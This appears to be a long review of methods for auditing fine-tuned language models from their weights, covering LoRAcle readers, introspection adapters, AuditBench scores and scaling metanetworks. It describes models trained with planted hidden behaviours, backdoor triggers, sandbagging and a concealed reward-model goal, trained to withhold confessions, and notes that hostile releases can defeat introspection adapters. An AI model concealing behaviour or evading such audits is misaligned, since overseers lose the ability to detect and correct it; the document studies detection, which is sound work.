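A language model can write a plausible description of a fine-tune without using the weights, so the developers needed a control. They measured the reader's loss on the correct answers for 181 LoRAs it had not seen in training, under three conditions. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the reader gives to each correct token, so lower is better.

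The loss was 1.80 with the LoRA's own tokens, 2.49 with random tokens, and 2.68 with tokens from another LoRA. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 17%, 8% and 7% for each correct token.

A reader that ignored the tokens would score the same in all three conditions. The order of the last two also suggests that the reader uses them, because random tokens leave it with a general guess about what fine-tunes contain, whereas another LoRA's tokens push it towards a specific wrong answer. These results are good evidence that the reader extracts something from the weights, but they don't show how much detail, because the LoRAs cover very different subjects and recognising the subject alone would lower the loss considerably. According to *LoRAcle*, the reader is reliable about subject and style but sometimes attaches the wrong name to a correct event.

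The method can also fail completely for reasons that look minor, such as the length of the injected vectors. A developer who publishes on Hugging Face as ceselder trained a reader for Olmo-3.1-32B and reported the results in *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)*. When the injected vectors were twice as long as in the formula above, the difference between correct and swapped tokens was 0.544 on 150 unseen LoRAs. At the formula's length, which works for the 30B Qwen model, the difference was about zero.

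A similar failure occurred with LoRAs of varying rank. *Dynamic-rank LoRAcle (v2, rslora)*, by ceselder, describes a first version that never learned to use the tokens, and a second that did after a change in how the training LoRAs were scaled. In the card, ceselder attributes the failure to token strengths that varied 32-fold between ranks. This is puzzling, since the card describes the injected tokens as normalised. The scaling also affects how a LoRA trains, and that may have caused the failure.

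### Scores on AuditBench

Describing web documents is very different from exposing a hidden loyalty, so the developers also test their readers on AuditBench. Sheshadri and colleagues built its 56 models by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. Some behaviours, such as flattering every user, are easy to notice, while others, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, appear only in certain situations.

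One way of planting a behaviour is to train the model on 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrate it. The other is to train it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which it supposedly showed the behaviour, which teaches it to act as they describe. An automated system then tries to make each model admit to its behaviour, and a language model rewrites the successful confessions so that they reveal nothing. Half of the models train only on the rewritten replies. The other half train with KTO, which also steers them away from the original confessions and makes them harder to audit. The main set of models uses Llama-3.3-70B, and a second set uses Qwen3-14B, the base model of the readers discussed next.

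*LoRAcles* claims the best results so far on AuditBench and the first non-trivial success by any tool at describing semantic backdoor triggers, where the trigger is a kind of content rather than a fixed string. The model cards give scores for particular versions, which depend heavily on the counting method.

The reader for LoRAs of varying rank answered each of three questions twice for every model. At least one of the six answers identified the hidden behaviour for 27 of the 56 models (48.2%), but only 13.1% of all answers were right. These figures are compatible. If each answer had an independent 13.1% chance of being right, at least one of the six would be right for 1 − 0.869⁶ ≈ 57% of models.

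Which figure matters depends on what the auditor does next. One good lead among six is useful if the auditor can easily test every suggestion, but an auditor who has to rely on a single answer will get a wrong one about seven times out of eight. Even among the 27 models for which the reader succeeded at least once, only about 27% of its answers were right.

A later version did much better. *blessed_run_2* (ceselder, 2026) reports at least one correct answer for 44 of 56 models (78.6%), with 56.0% of all answers correct. The main change was reinforcement learning, in which the reader generated 16 answers to each prompt and a judge model rewarded the better ones. For the 44 models with at least one correct answer, about 71% of answers were right, which is consistent enough that an auditor could get a usable signal from them.

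These scores may be too high, for three reasons. First, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, was the judge in both training and testing, so the reader may have learned what this judge accepts as well as how to read weights. Second, ceselder chose the released version partly for its results on the test sets. A slightly later version scored 35% on backdoor triggers, down from 60%. Third, the variable-rank version was likewise the one with the highest AuditBench score in its training run.

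The third reason is noise. In a separate test that varied the number of directions, the variable-rank reader with 32 directions gave a correct answer for 35.7% of models, compared with 48.2% in the headline test. ceselder describes the headline test as using the same input format as training. If that is the only difference, changing the format reduces the number of models with a correct answer by seven out of 56.

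Grading can matter even more. ceselder warns that grading answers against loose paraphrases of the hidden behaviours, instead of the official descriptions, inflates scores by a factor of 1.3 to 2.5, so a reader with a true score of 20% would appear to score between 26% and 50%. Swadha and colleagues met a similar problem when they scored reconstructed instructions with two judge models. One judge's scores were 7 to 21 points higher than the other's, and it accepted "cherry-pick supporting data" as a match for an instruction to avoid cherry-picking.

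These figures are not directly comparable with those of AuditBench's own investigator, a language model that questions each model and may use extra tools. The investigator succeeded 58.0% of the time with its best tool, but that was on the larger Llama models, and it was allowed ten guesses, only one of which had to be correct. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that tools which produced accurate evidence in isolation often failed to help the investigator, because it ignored them or followed false leads. The LoRAcle scores measure the reader in isolation, so it could be less useful in an actual investigation.

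The labels on the smaller models may be unreliable too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their stated behaviour in more than half of their responses to suitable prompts and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. A weight reader could identify what the developers trained into the other six and be scored as correct, even though those models failed the screening. A correct account of the training would still be useful to an auditor, but it may not predict how the model behaves.

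### More LoRAs, slightly better readers

Training on more LoRAs is a promising way to improve the approach, since developers can keep producing them from ordinary documents. *LoRAcles* reports that performance rises smoothly up to 100,000 training LoRAs, though scaling further may require changes to the method.

The development record *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras* is less tidy and covers five readers for Qwen3-14B, all trained without reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of models with at least one correct answer and, in brackets, the percentage of all answers that were correct.

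| Training LoRAs | AuditBench (56 models) | Backdoor triggers (20 models) | Other unfamiliar models (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 14.3 (4.8) | 40 (15.0) | 18.5 (10.5) |
| 5,000 | 25.0 (8.3) | 15 (8.8) | 33.3 (12.7) |
| 7,500 | 19.6 (7.1) | 20 (8.8) | 29.6 (14.1) |
| 10,000 | 23.2 (8.9) | 20 (6.2) | 29.6 (15.6) |
| 25,000 | 30.4 (9.8) | 15 (6.2) | 40.7 (16.8) |

On the unfamiliar models, the share of correct answers rises at every step. On AuditBench it doubles overall but dips at 7,500 LoRAs, although the card describes the trend as "cleanly monotonic". The number of models whose backdoor triggers are recovered falls from eight out of 20 to three. Results from such a small set are noisy, but they show no sign of improvement. With a fourth set of 20 models included, the average share of correct answers rises only from 12.4% to 13.6% as the number of LoRAs grows tenfold. The loss on unseen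 LoRAs is lowest at 5,000.

According to the card, the readers' training differs only in the number of LoRAs, but its step counts imply that the first four readers saw two examples per LoRA and the last saw one. Total training also grew fivefold from the smallest run to the largest, so some of the improvement could come from longer training instead of more varied LoRAs.

These results suggest that the number of LoRAs was not the main reason for the high AuditBench scores. Ten times as many LoRAs raised the share of correct answers by 5 points, to 9.8%. The later version with reinforcement learning reached 56.0%, a difference far too large to explain by a moderately bigger dataset. This doesn't contradict the paper's claim, which covers a wider range and perhaps different measures.

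### Why another reader did much worse

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, obtained far lower rates with a related method. Their reader also started as Qwen3-14B and produces descriptions in words, but they add the weight difference directly to the reader's weights, ask it a general question such as what the model has just learned, and then remove the difference. The update therefore takes part in the reader's computation, and no SVD is needed. During training, all of the reader's weights could change while the updates stayed fixed.

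Each update taught either one fact or one behaviour from eight short question-and-answer examples. Chen and colleagues trained the reader on 8,592 updates of each kind. They dropped facts already present in the original model, and any facts or behaviours that the updates failed to teach. A quarter of the training episodes used an empty or random update, for which the correct response was that there was nothing to report.

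The test covered 100 unseen updates for facts and 100 for behaviours, and the reader gave 100 answers for each update. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours.

Part of the gap to LoRAcles comes from stricter grading. The judge marked a fact correct only if the answer gave the complete statement, including the subject, the value and any necessary qualification. A reader that identifies the topic but gets the name wrong, as the 30B LoRAcle sometimes does, would fail. The behaviours were also more varied, since Chen and colleagues began with 10,000, each with its own scope, while AuditBench has only 14, including broad habits such as flattery.

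The updates also differ. An AuditBench model learns its behaviour from thousands of transcripts or documents, which probably changes the weights more strongly and consistently than eight examples do. But the LoRAs that LoRAcles train on come from small document sets too, so weak updates cannot fully explain the gap. The gap is also larger because Chen and colleagues allowed 100 answers, while the LoRAcle tests allowed six.

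Strict grading doesn't explain everything either. Chen and colleagues also ran a swap test that measures loss and needs no judge. The Imprint Reader's loss was 0.13 lower with the correct update than with another of the same kind, whereas the 30B LoRAcle's difference was 0.87. The two numbers come from different texts and models, so their ratio means little. Still, they suggest that the Imprint Reader extracts less about the particular update, either because its task is harder or because its method is weaker. To find out which, someone would have to test both readers on the same updates, and nobody has.

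### When a reader ignores the weights

Swadha and colleagues provide a more direct warning. They tried to reconstruct the written instructions, typically a few hundred to a few thousand words, from which a LoRA was made. In one of their methods, which is broadly similar to a LoRAcle, a small network compresses the whole LoRA into a short sequence of vectors, and a language model learns to write the instructions from these vectors and a list of related words and sentences. They trained on about 11,000 examples.

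The best version recovered 22.7% of the key instructions with the correct LoRA and 22.5% with the wrong one, so the compressed weights contributed almost nothing. The writer relied on the accompanying text and on its general knowledge of such documents. Measured by loss, the correct LoRA supplied about one bit of information for a 1,000-token document, while identifying the right document among the 11,000 would take 13.4 bits.

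The weights did contain the information, because a different network, trained to match LoRAs with documents, picked the right match out of 237 in all 37 test cases. When Swadha and colleagues instead attached the LoRA to its base model and trained a small adapter so that the combination would write the document, recovery rose to between 39% and 44%. With a wrong LoRA, it was about 1.5%. Much of that success depends on LoRAs that had stored the document's text during training.

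This doesn't refute LoRAcles, whose swap test had a very different result. The LoRAcles readers receive thousands of vectors that fit the language model's residual stream, while the network of Swadha and colleagues had to learn its own short code. The LoRAs that network read were also harder to tell apart. On average, two of them had a cosine similarity of 0.88, where 1 means pointing in the same direction, and only 11.6% of their energy (the sum of their squared entries) was specific to one document.

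The control is still needed here, because AuditBench has few behaviours and several are common faults of language models, so a reader might score by guessing. It is somewhat reassuring that the first variable-rank LoRAcle, which never learned to use its tokens, scored 0% on AuditBench. But reinforcement learning could make guessing more successful by teaching a reader which kinds of hidden behaviour are likely. It would be useful to give the version that scored 78.6% another model's tokens and measure how often its answers still match the behaviour.

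### Hallucination and the most salient change

The developers report that LoRAcles are prone to hallucination and currently reveal only the most salient changes in behaviour, which restricts their use beyond narrow fine-tunes.

Even a small hallucination can have large consequences. For example, a reader might correctly detect a hidden loyalty but name the wrong country. A reader might also report a problem in a harmless model. AuditBench cannot measure how often that happens, because all 56 of its models have hidden behaviors. An auditor who screens mostly legitimate fine-tunes needs to know what the reader reports about them. The Imprint Reader's training included empty and random updates to try to teach it when to report nothing. Its loss on these examples fell quickly, but an ordinary, harmless fine-tune is a harder case than random noise.

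The reader detects only salient changes partly because of its design. It receives the strongest directions of each weight change, which may not include the behaviour that concerns an auditor. On AuditBench, planting the behaviour alone uses a rank-64 LoRA, which has four times as many directions as the standard LoRAcle reads. In ceselder's test, the reader identified the behaviour in 8.9% of models when given one direction per matrix side, 35.7% when given 16 and 42.9% when given 48. The rate fell to 32.1% with 64 directions, but the reader had been trained on no more than 32.

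More directions may not be enough if most fine-tunes share the strongest ones. Swadha and colleagues looked up the words that their LoRAs' output directions pointed to. Only 40% of the top words appeared in the document behind each LoRA, but 73% did after they subtracted the average of all the LoRAs. The same step might help a LoRAcle if the auditor has enough comparable fine-tunes to average. A post on the forum LessWrong, *svd on weight differences for model auditing*, points out that all of AuditBench's models were fine-tuned with LoRA, which suits methods of this kind.

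Commercial fine-tuning is a harder case because it may change a model's tone, formatting, refusals and coding ability at the same time, and a planted behaviour could be a small part of that change. A LoRAcle could accurately describe the fine-tune as training in polite conversation and better code, and still miss the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their narrowly trained models may be easier to audit than models in which a bad tendency develops more diffusely.

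## The case for computing with the weights instead of reading them

A LoRAcle has to infer what a fine-tuned model would do from a compressed description of how its weights changed. An auditor who has the weights could instead run the model and observe what it does. On this third view, weights are instructions, much like a program's code, and we find out what they mean by carrying them out.

Running a model avoids several problems that take up much of the work on metanetworks. Researchers don't have to build a transformer's symmetries into a graph, because weights that differ only by a symmetry compute the same function. They also don't have to compress the weights, since running the model uses every weight at its actual value, and the hardware and software for running models with billions of weights already exist.

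Running a model only shows what it does with the inputs it is given, which limits this approach. Goel and colleagues and Shenoy and colleagues partly get around this by attaching an adapter that makes the model describe its own fine-tuning, so the auditor can ask about a hidden behaviour without triggering it.

### One adapter for thousands of fine-tuned models

Goel and colleagues' method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, is meant to answer an auditor's questions, in words, about how a fine-tuned model differs from its base model. Finding the answer for a given model is hard, but it is easy to choose an answer first and then fine-tune a model to make it true. Goel and colleagues did this for 4,760 topics. For each topic, they had a language model write chat replies in the style of an enthusiast, then used a rank-1 LoRA to train a copy of the base model to reply the same way. As with the basketball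 backdoor in the first section, each copy had its own three-digit trigger, the start of a "SEP code".

They then trained a single rank-16 adapter on 4,660 of these copies. Let Δᵢ be the fine-tuning change in copy i, S the shared adapter, q the question and yᵢ the correct answer. Training adjusts S to minimise

L(S) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | q; W₀ + Δᵢ + S),

where W₀ stands for the base weights, n is the number of copies, and P is the probability that the combined model gives to the whole answer. W₀ and every Δᵢ stay frozen.

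The question is always "What topic were you trained on?", and S is the same for every copy. If one copy learned about basketball and another about Harry Potter, only Δᵢ differs between the two calculations. The adapter cannot do well on both by storing one answer, so it has to make the model's reply depend on Δᵢ. It can do this by getting the model to report what Δᵢ contains, but also by recognising each training copy and recalling its answer. Boëlle and colleagues found that an adapter trained on 520 models soon memorised them, so adapters should be judged by their results on new models.

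With Qwen3-4B as the base, a judge model gave answers produced with the adapter an average of 4.76 out of 5 on 100 copies that the adapter had not seen. Answers to the same question without the adapter averaged 1.21. Asking 20 ordinary questions and having another language model guess the topic from the replies scored 1.38, but this method did about as well as the adapter when the questions began with the correct trigger.

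The adapter also worked on a kind of trigger absent from its training. It scored 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character at the start of a message, and 4.58 when the character could be anywhere in the message. It still performed well on higher-rank LoRAs. When fine-tuning had changed all the weights, the Gemma3-4B adapter still did well, but the Qwen3-4B adapter did clearly worse.

The topic adapter failed on models fine-tuned in a different way. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to name the headline behind a set of invented news stories, and it scored 4.22 on that task with Qwen3-4B. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the same models, compared with 1.00 for asking without any adapter. The news adapter did no better on hidden topics. Each adapter had learned to answer one question about one type of change, but an auditor usually doesn't know what type of change to expect.

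### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues tried to overcome this narrowness by moving to Llama-3.3-70B and using a much more varied set of 682 training models in eight categories, while keeping essentially the same training objective. Some models bring up tidal pools in any conversation, some always choose the cheapest home, and some answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. Others play harmful or harmless roles, show a quirk only occasionally, or have a harmful habit mixed in with harmless distractions. They also removed easy clues, for instance by rewriting replies that stated the model's rule outright.

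The researchers added a second stage of training to discourage invented reports. The adapter first described models held back from the main training, and a judge scored each description from 1 to 10. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train the adapter to favour descriptions that scored at least 7 over ones that scored at least two points lower, and to favour the true description of a model over descriptions of unrelated behaviours.

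On AuditBench, an investigator using the adapter succeeded 59% of the time. The next best tool reached 53%, and the best other tool that examines the model's internals reached 44%. This is a good result, but the real lead may be smaller, because the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its best tool. Shenoy and colleagues also say that the six categories used for this adapter gave the best overall performance of those they tried. If they judged that on the test models, the choice inflates the score slightly.

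Without the investigator, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. Its descriptions are useful as leads, but an auditor can't tell from this result how far to trust any one of them.

**Larger models describe themselves better.** Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for three sizes of Qwen3 on the same categories, without the second stage. On new behaviours from those categories, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an adapter, the share stayed below 10% at every size. Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important of their changes to Goel and colleagues' method. The trend is encouraging because most other methods in this field get harder to apply as models grow, but it covers only behaviours similar to the training examples.

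Training on more categories of behaviour helped less with unfamiliar models than with familiar kinds of behaviour. As the number of categories rose from one to seven, the 14-billion-weight model's rate on familiar kinds rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. Its rate on AuditBench rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off. The LoRAcle trained on 25,000 LoRAs, also without a second stage, answered correctly 9.8% of the time on AuditBench models with the same base. The comparison is rough because the questions and judges differ, but it shows no clear advantage for running the fine-tuned model at that size.

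Some of the other tests were much further from the training data. One used the nine models from the first section that answer harmful requests in cipher. A summariser chose the five most likely behaviours from 100 of the adapter's reports on each model, and one of the five was right 57.8% of the time. The reports mentioned that the models didn't refuse harmful requests, but never mentioned the cipher. Another model had learned 52 habits that all served one hidden goal, a high score from the reward model used in training. It reported 16 of the habits with the adapter and two without, but it never reported the goal.

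The adapter can even describe behaviour that was in the model before the adapter's training began. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with two AuditBench behaviours. The adapter reported them 22% and 26% of the time when fine-tuning had added them afterwards, and 8% and 10% of the time when they were there from the start. The latter rates are low, but a method that reads only the weight difference could not detect behaviours present from the start, because the difference would not contain them.

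### False reports and hostile releases

The main known weakness is false alarms. The adapter often reports behaviours of the models it was trained on when it is applied to the original Llama model. A test on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) gives some idea of the scale. The adapter reported some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from two models that do it, and in 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models that don't. If one model in 100 sandbagged, a single such report would raise the probability that a given model sandbags from 1% to only about 2%.

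The mix of models used to train the adapter also affects its reports. When the training set included 100 models with harmless roles, the average rate of correct descriptions on the AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report harm. An adapter trained mostly on harmful models would presumably have the opposite bias, which would raise its score on a benchmark where every model has a hidden behavior.

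Other researchers have since shown that a hostile party who releases a model's weights can defeat introspection adapters. The adapters' developers had assumed that the training pipeline could be trusted.

### How this differs from an outside reader

Both a LoRAcle and an introspection adapter produce an answer in words, and both involve training an adapter on many fine-tuned models. The difference lies in where the weight change Δ goes. With R for the outside reader's adapter, the two methods compute

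outside reader: P(answer | question, tokens made from Δ; W₀ + R)

self-description: P(answer | question; W₀ + Δ + S).

In the first line, Δ is data for a model that the auditor controls. The fine-tuned model never runs, and a bad fine-tune can mislead the reader only through its tokens. In the second line, Δ is part of the model that produces the answer. The auditor gets the full effect of the change, but has to rely on a model that someone else may have trained to withhold information. Goel and colleagues add that the adapter may interfere with the change it is supposed to describe, and that the combined model has no access to the unmodified base for comparison.

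The best argument for accepting these risks is that the fine-tuned model already uses the information, so the adapter only has to get the model to report it. On Qwen3-14B, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of a rank-16 adapter in every layer. Adding one fixed vector at one layer raised the rate of correct reports to 2.38 times the rate without an adapter. An adapter this small can hardly contain a general method for decoding weights.

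Swadha and colleagues' results also support computing with the weights. They recovered far more of the written instructions by attaching a LoRA to its base model than by compressing it for a separate reader. But the Imprint Reader also adds the update to a running model, and it did poorly, so computing with the weights is evidently not enough to get a good description.

### General-purpose models and small networks

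In November 2026 a different group, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), revived the idea of reading weights directly. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they gave small networks to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI with no special training for the task. They reported that it could read and write weights "natively", and they expect language models to start optimising weights by reasoning about them.

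Honnibal (2026) pointed out the next day, in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, that the experiments used quite different methods. The table lists the experiments that involve understanding or repairing a trained network.

| Task | Weights | What Astra worked with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,253 | Raw numbers | 4 of 4 correct |
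| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | Raw numbers | 3 of 3 correct |
| Repair a controller for a simulated car | 172,000 | Raw numbers and a record of one failure | Success rose from 0% to 100% |
| Name a small transformer's language and find its copying heads | 7.2 million | Code, without running the network | 3 of 3 correct |
| Tell which of two language models flatters users | 270 million | Code, without running the models | Failed |
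| The same, with attention patterns visible | 270 million | Code, and runs on up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 correct |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Code, and runs on up to 50 batches of problems | Score rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

The only networks on which Astra worked from raw numbers alone had fewer than 200,000 weights. With every real language model it wrote code, and it succeeded only when it could also run the model. In the flattery test, which is the closest to an audit, Astra failed all four attempts from the weights. Maier (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Programming* that Astra had a one in eight chance of making its three later correct choices by luck.

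The mathematics result is impressive, but it came from diagnosis by experiment. Astra noticed that the Qwen model kept repeating itself, traced this to one direction that two layers were writing, and removed the direction by changing 131,072 weights. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. With 25 batches instead of 50, the score reached only 14.1%, though each batch count was tried only once, so luck may explain part of the gap.

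Reading the game networks was easier than it sounds, because the prompt labelled the input channels, for example as "agent" or "moving objects", and each first-layer weight belonged to a known square of the game's grid. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, used three lines of Python to turn those weights into pictures in which most of the games are recognisable. Astra was still using the weights' values, since shuffling them within each matrix reduced its answers to chance level in independent re-runs that Liu and Yang cite.

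Two further studies used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 without tools. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave it image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Claude did some arithmetic accurately and worked out that one network had stopped training after about three updates. Its account of what the networks had learned was less reliable. When Ahmed renumbered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier, Claude correctly found which outputs formed the two main groups, but then named the outputs in the dataset's usual order and so labelled the truck output "horse". It also mistook a 99.57% accurate classifier of satellite images for one that recognises animals. Most of these results come from single runs, but they suggest that Claude filled gaps with its knowledge of famous datasets.

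The second study came closer to a practical audit. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks to decide whether a radiotherapy request could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. Most had 433 weights and biases. Given only those numbers and the four rules the network should follow, Claude named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks. It repaired all 16, typically by changing three numbers. It was much worse at recognising sound networks, and cleared only two of five without being pressed for a verdict. The same faulty rules and shifted thresholds could also be detected with simple statistics on the weights, although Nusrat and Nusrat chose those statistics knowing what kinds of flaw to look for.

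### Does access to the weights matter?

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested this directly. They trained networks with 105 to 38,401 weights to predict deaths among simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage. Some networks had learned a planted relationship, such as a risk that climbs once a laboratory value passes 6, and others had not. GPT-6 Astra had to explain each network under one of three conditions: seeing the weights without any tools, running calculations on the weights, or running calculations with access only to the network's predictions.

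Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found a threshold in all three runs but an interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three. When it could run calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, including those on the largest networks, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. Its results were not measurably different when it saw only the networks' predictions.

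The same held when Liu and Yang trained a network on records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all six runs with calculations, including three in which it had no access to the weights. A script that tried combinations of patient characteristics found nearly the same group in under a second, though it set the age limit at 70 and its designers knew what form the bias took. Astra did worst at repair, the only task that required the weights. Even with calculations, it missed the requested tolerance for patients outside the group, and a simple script did slightly better.

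These results support only half of the third view. Astra got them through computation, but it didn't need the weights, so an outsider who could query the network would have done as well. Finding hidden topics did require the weights. Twenty ordinary questions revealed almost nothing, while an adapter, which nobody can attach without the weights, revealed the topic. The two cases probably differ because Liu and Yang's networks have at most 20 inputs and the planted relationships affect ordinary patients, so a systematic sweep will find them, whereas ordinary questions to a language model don't begin with the SEP code that would bring out the hidden topic.

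### When nobody tries the right input

People who favour reading weights reply that running a model is only as informative as the inputs. Suppose that, in a network's training data, every request that broke the rule about the jaw also broke the rule about the maximum dose. As Nusrat and Nusrat explain, the network may learn to check only the dose, and it will then pass every test drawn from the same data. The absence of the jaw check is still visible in the weights.

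A deliberate trigger is harder to find by testing, because its designer can make it as rare as they like. In three of Nusrat and Nusrat's networks, requests with a missing structure wrongly went to automated planning if the target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Volumes ran from 80 to 400, so this window covers one eightieth of the range. If a fifth of requests have a missing structure, one random request in 400 meets both conditions, and 150 random requests have only about a 31% chance of including one. Testing about 400,000 requests against the written rules exposed every flaw in the study. For a language model, though, nobody can write down the correct response to every possible message, and the number of possible triggers is practically unlimited.

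The reply is weaker against Diff Interpretation Tuning, which revealed hidden topics without anyone typing the trigger. But when Goel and colleagues retrained their adapter to report the trigger's three digits instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of five models. They compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it may print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so could take impractically long.

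Reading the weights doesn't remove that difficulty, since a reader of such a program would also see only the stored value. Claude found just one of the three volume triggers, even though the networks were small enough to print on a few pages. Knowing the behaviour may be enough for an auditor who only has to decide whether to accept the model, but not for one who has to work out whether somebody has already used the trigger.

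## Can a metanetwork process billions of parameters?

Claude checked the radiotherapy networks by reading a few hundred numbers. A large language model has billions, and the first obstacle to reading them all is computer memory. A graph metanetwork gives every weight a feature vector, a short list of numbers that it updates in each round of message passing. If each vector has 64 numbers of two bytes, one round's features for 70 billion weights take up

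70 × 10⁹ × 64 × 2 bytes ≈ 9 × 10¹² bytes,

or about 9 terabytes. Training needs much more, because it has to keep intermediate results in order to compute gradients. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* gives measurements for vision transformers (ViTs), which are transformers that classify images. For a ViT with about 21 million weights, one round with vectors of length 52 took about 56 gigabytes per training step, roughly 27 times as much as the features alone. A second round did not fit on the 64-gigabyte GPU. Memory grows in proportion to the number of weights, so the same step on a 70-billion-weight model would need about 180 terabytes, or more than 2,500 such GPUs. The version of Wolanowsky and colleagues' graph that captures the symmetries of attention exactly would need even more.

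Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this cost, and each of them discards something.

### Sampling, slicing and summarising

The simplest way to handle a larger network is to skip most of its connections. In *Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks*, Knyazev, Moudgil and colleagues (2024) built NiNo, a graph metanetwork that speeds up training by predicting future weights. Every 1,000 training steps, NiNo takes five recent states of the weights and predicts a later one, from which ordinary training continues. The researchers trained NiNo on networks with up to 1.6 million weights, then applied it to a Llama-style language model with 111 million. To avoid running out of memory, they computed messages along only 5% of the edges. Each neuron averages its incoming messages, so a random sample still gives a fair estimate. Even so, one prediction took 13 seconds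 and 77 gigabytes of memory, partly because NiNo has to output a new value for every weight.

NiNo cut the number of steps the Llama-style model needed to reach a target by about 30%, but this is only weak evidence that sampling would work in an audit. In the tests on smaller networks, NiNo saved 49% of training steps on average, and a simpler predictor that used each weight's history separately, without any messages, already saved 40%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the weights' histories, which sampling does not affect. An auditor usually has one checkpoint and no history. A change spread across a whole matrix would probably survive sampling, but if a hidden function depended on ten particular weights, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time and would almost never include all of them.

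*Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning* (Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth, 2024) presents SANE, a method that processes all of a model's weights a piece at a time. SANE cuts each weight matrix into rows and each row into tokens of a fixed length. A transformer encodes one window of consecutive tokens at a time, and the average of all the resulting vectors represents the model. The transformer learns to encode the weights mainly by reconstructing them from these vectors. The window's size determines how much memory training needs, so in principle the input model can be any size. The researchers trained SANE on ResNet-18 image classifiers with about 12 million weights, roughly a thousand times more than in earlier work of this kind, and also applied it to the larger ResNet-101.

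In return, SANE gives up the graph, so a weight in one window has no link to the weights in a distant one, even if they belong to the same neuron. It also reorders each model's neurons beforehand to match a reference model as closely as possible, instead of building in symmetry. For an auditor, the averaging may be the worst drawback. With 256 weights per token, a 70-billion-weight model would have about 270 million tokens. If tampering altered 1,000 of them, they would make up less than four millionths of the average.

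According to *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks*, later work has applied SANE's approach to models from public repositories and to merging language models. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) extends accuracy prediction to networks that are still training. None of these applications requires finding a small hidden part of a model.

Layer statistics require the least computation. The seven summary numbers that Unterthiner and colleagues used for each group of weights can be computed in one pass through the weights. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers with seven large matrices each, which gives 80 × 7 × 7 = 3,920 numbers, but these don't record how the weights connect. The direction tokens that LoRAcles take as input keep more of the structure, but only for the difference between a model and a known base.

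### Pooling neurons into heads and layers

A hierarchical graph metanetwork shrinks the full graph in steps that follow the model's structure. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* introduced the design in November 2026. The metanetwork merges a transformer's neurons into attention heads and then layers, and a ResNet's neurons into layers and then blocks.

Each step starts with a map g that assigns every node to a group, such as its layer. The group becomes a single node u in a smaller graph, with the feature vector

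h′(u) = ρ({h(v) : g(v) = u}),

where h(v) is the vector of the original node v, and ρ is a pooling function that turns any number of vectors into one. Edges follow the same rule. Two groups share an edge if any of their members do, and this edge's vector pools the vectors of all the edges between them, so a whole weight matrix becomes one edge. In the experiments, ρ computes statistics such as the mean, maximum and standard deviation and passes them through a small learned network.

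The two-neuron network from the first section has incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights 3 and 5. Pooling its hidden layer merges the incoming weights into an edge with mean 0.5, maximum 2 and standard deviation 1.5. As with layer statistics, these values are the same after a harmless reordering of the neurons as after a swap of the incoming weights alone.

The design handles this by running a round of message passing before it pools. Neuron A's vector can then combine its incoming weight of 2 with its outgoing weight of 3, for instance as the product 6, while neuron B's product is −5. Swapping only the incoming weights changes the products to −3 and 10, which changes the pooled statistics. Reordering the neurons with both their weights still gives 6 and −5, so the answer stays the same.

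Attention heads need an extra step. The first pooling merges the neurons within each head, so their order no longer matters. The heads are still interchangeable, and message passing on this smaller graph treats them alike until the next pooling merges them. Layers are not interchangeable, so labels identify each one for the metanetwork. The design accounts for these reorderings, but the researchers have not tested it with the continuous symmetries of attention.

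Pooling shrinks the graph of the 21-million-weight ViT from 19.8 million edges to 363 in the graph of heads and 123 in the graph of layers.

### What the hierarchy saves

Suppose the input network has L layers of width d, and therefore about Ld² weights. A flat graph metanetwork, which never pools its graph until the final prediction, runs K rounds with vectors of length w. Its costs grow in proportion to

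memory: Ld²Kw

time: Ld²Kw².

A two-level hierarchical metanetwork runs k₁ rounds with vectors of length w₁ on the full graph, then k₂ rounds with vectors of length w₂ on the graph of layers. Its costs grow in proportion to

memory: Ld²(k₁ + 1)w₁ + Lk₂w₂

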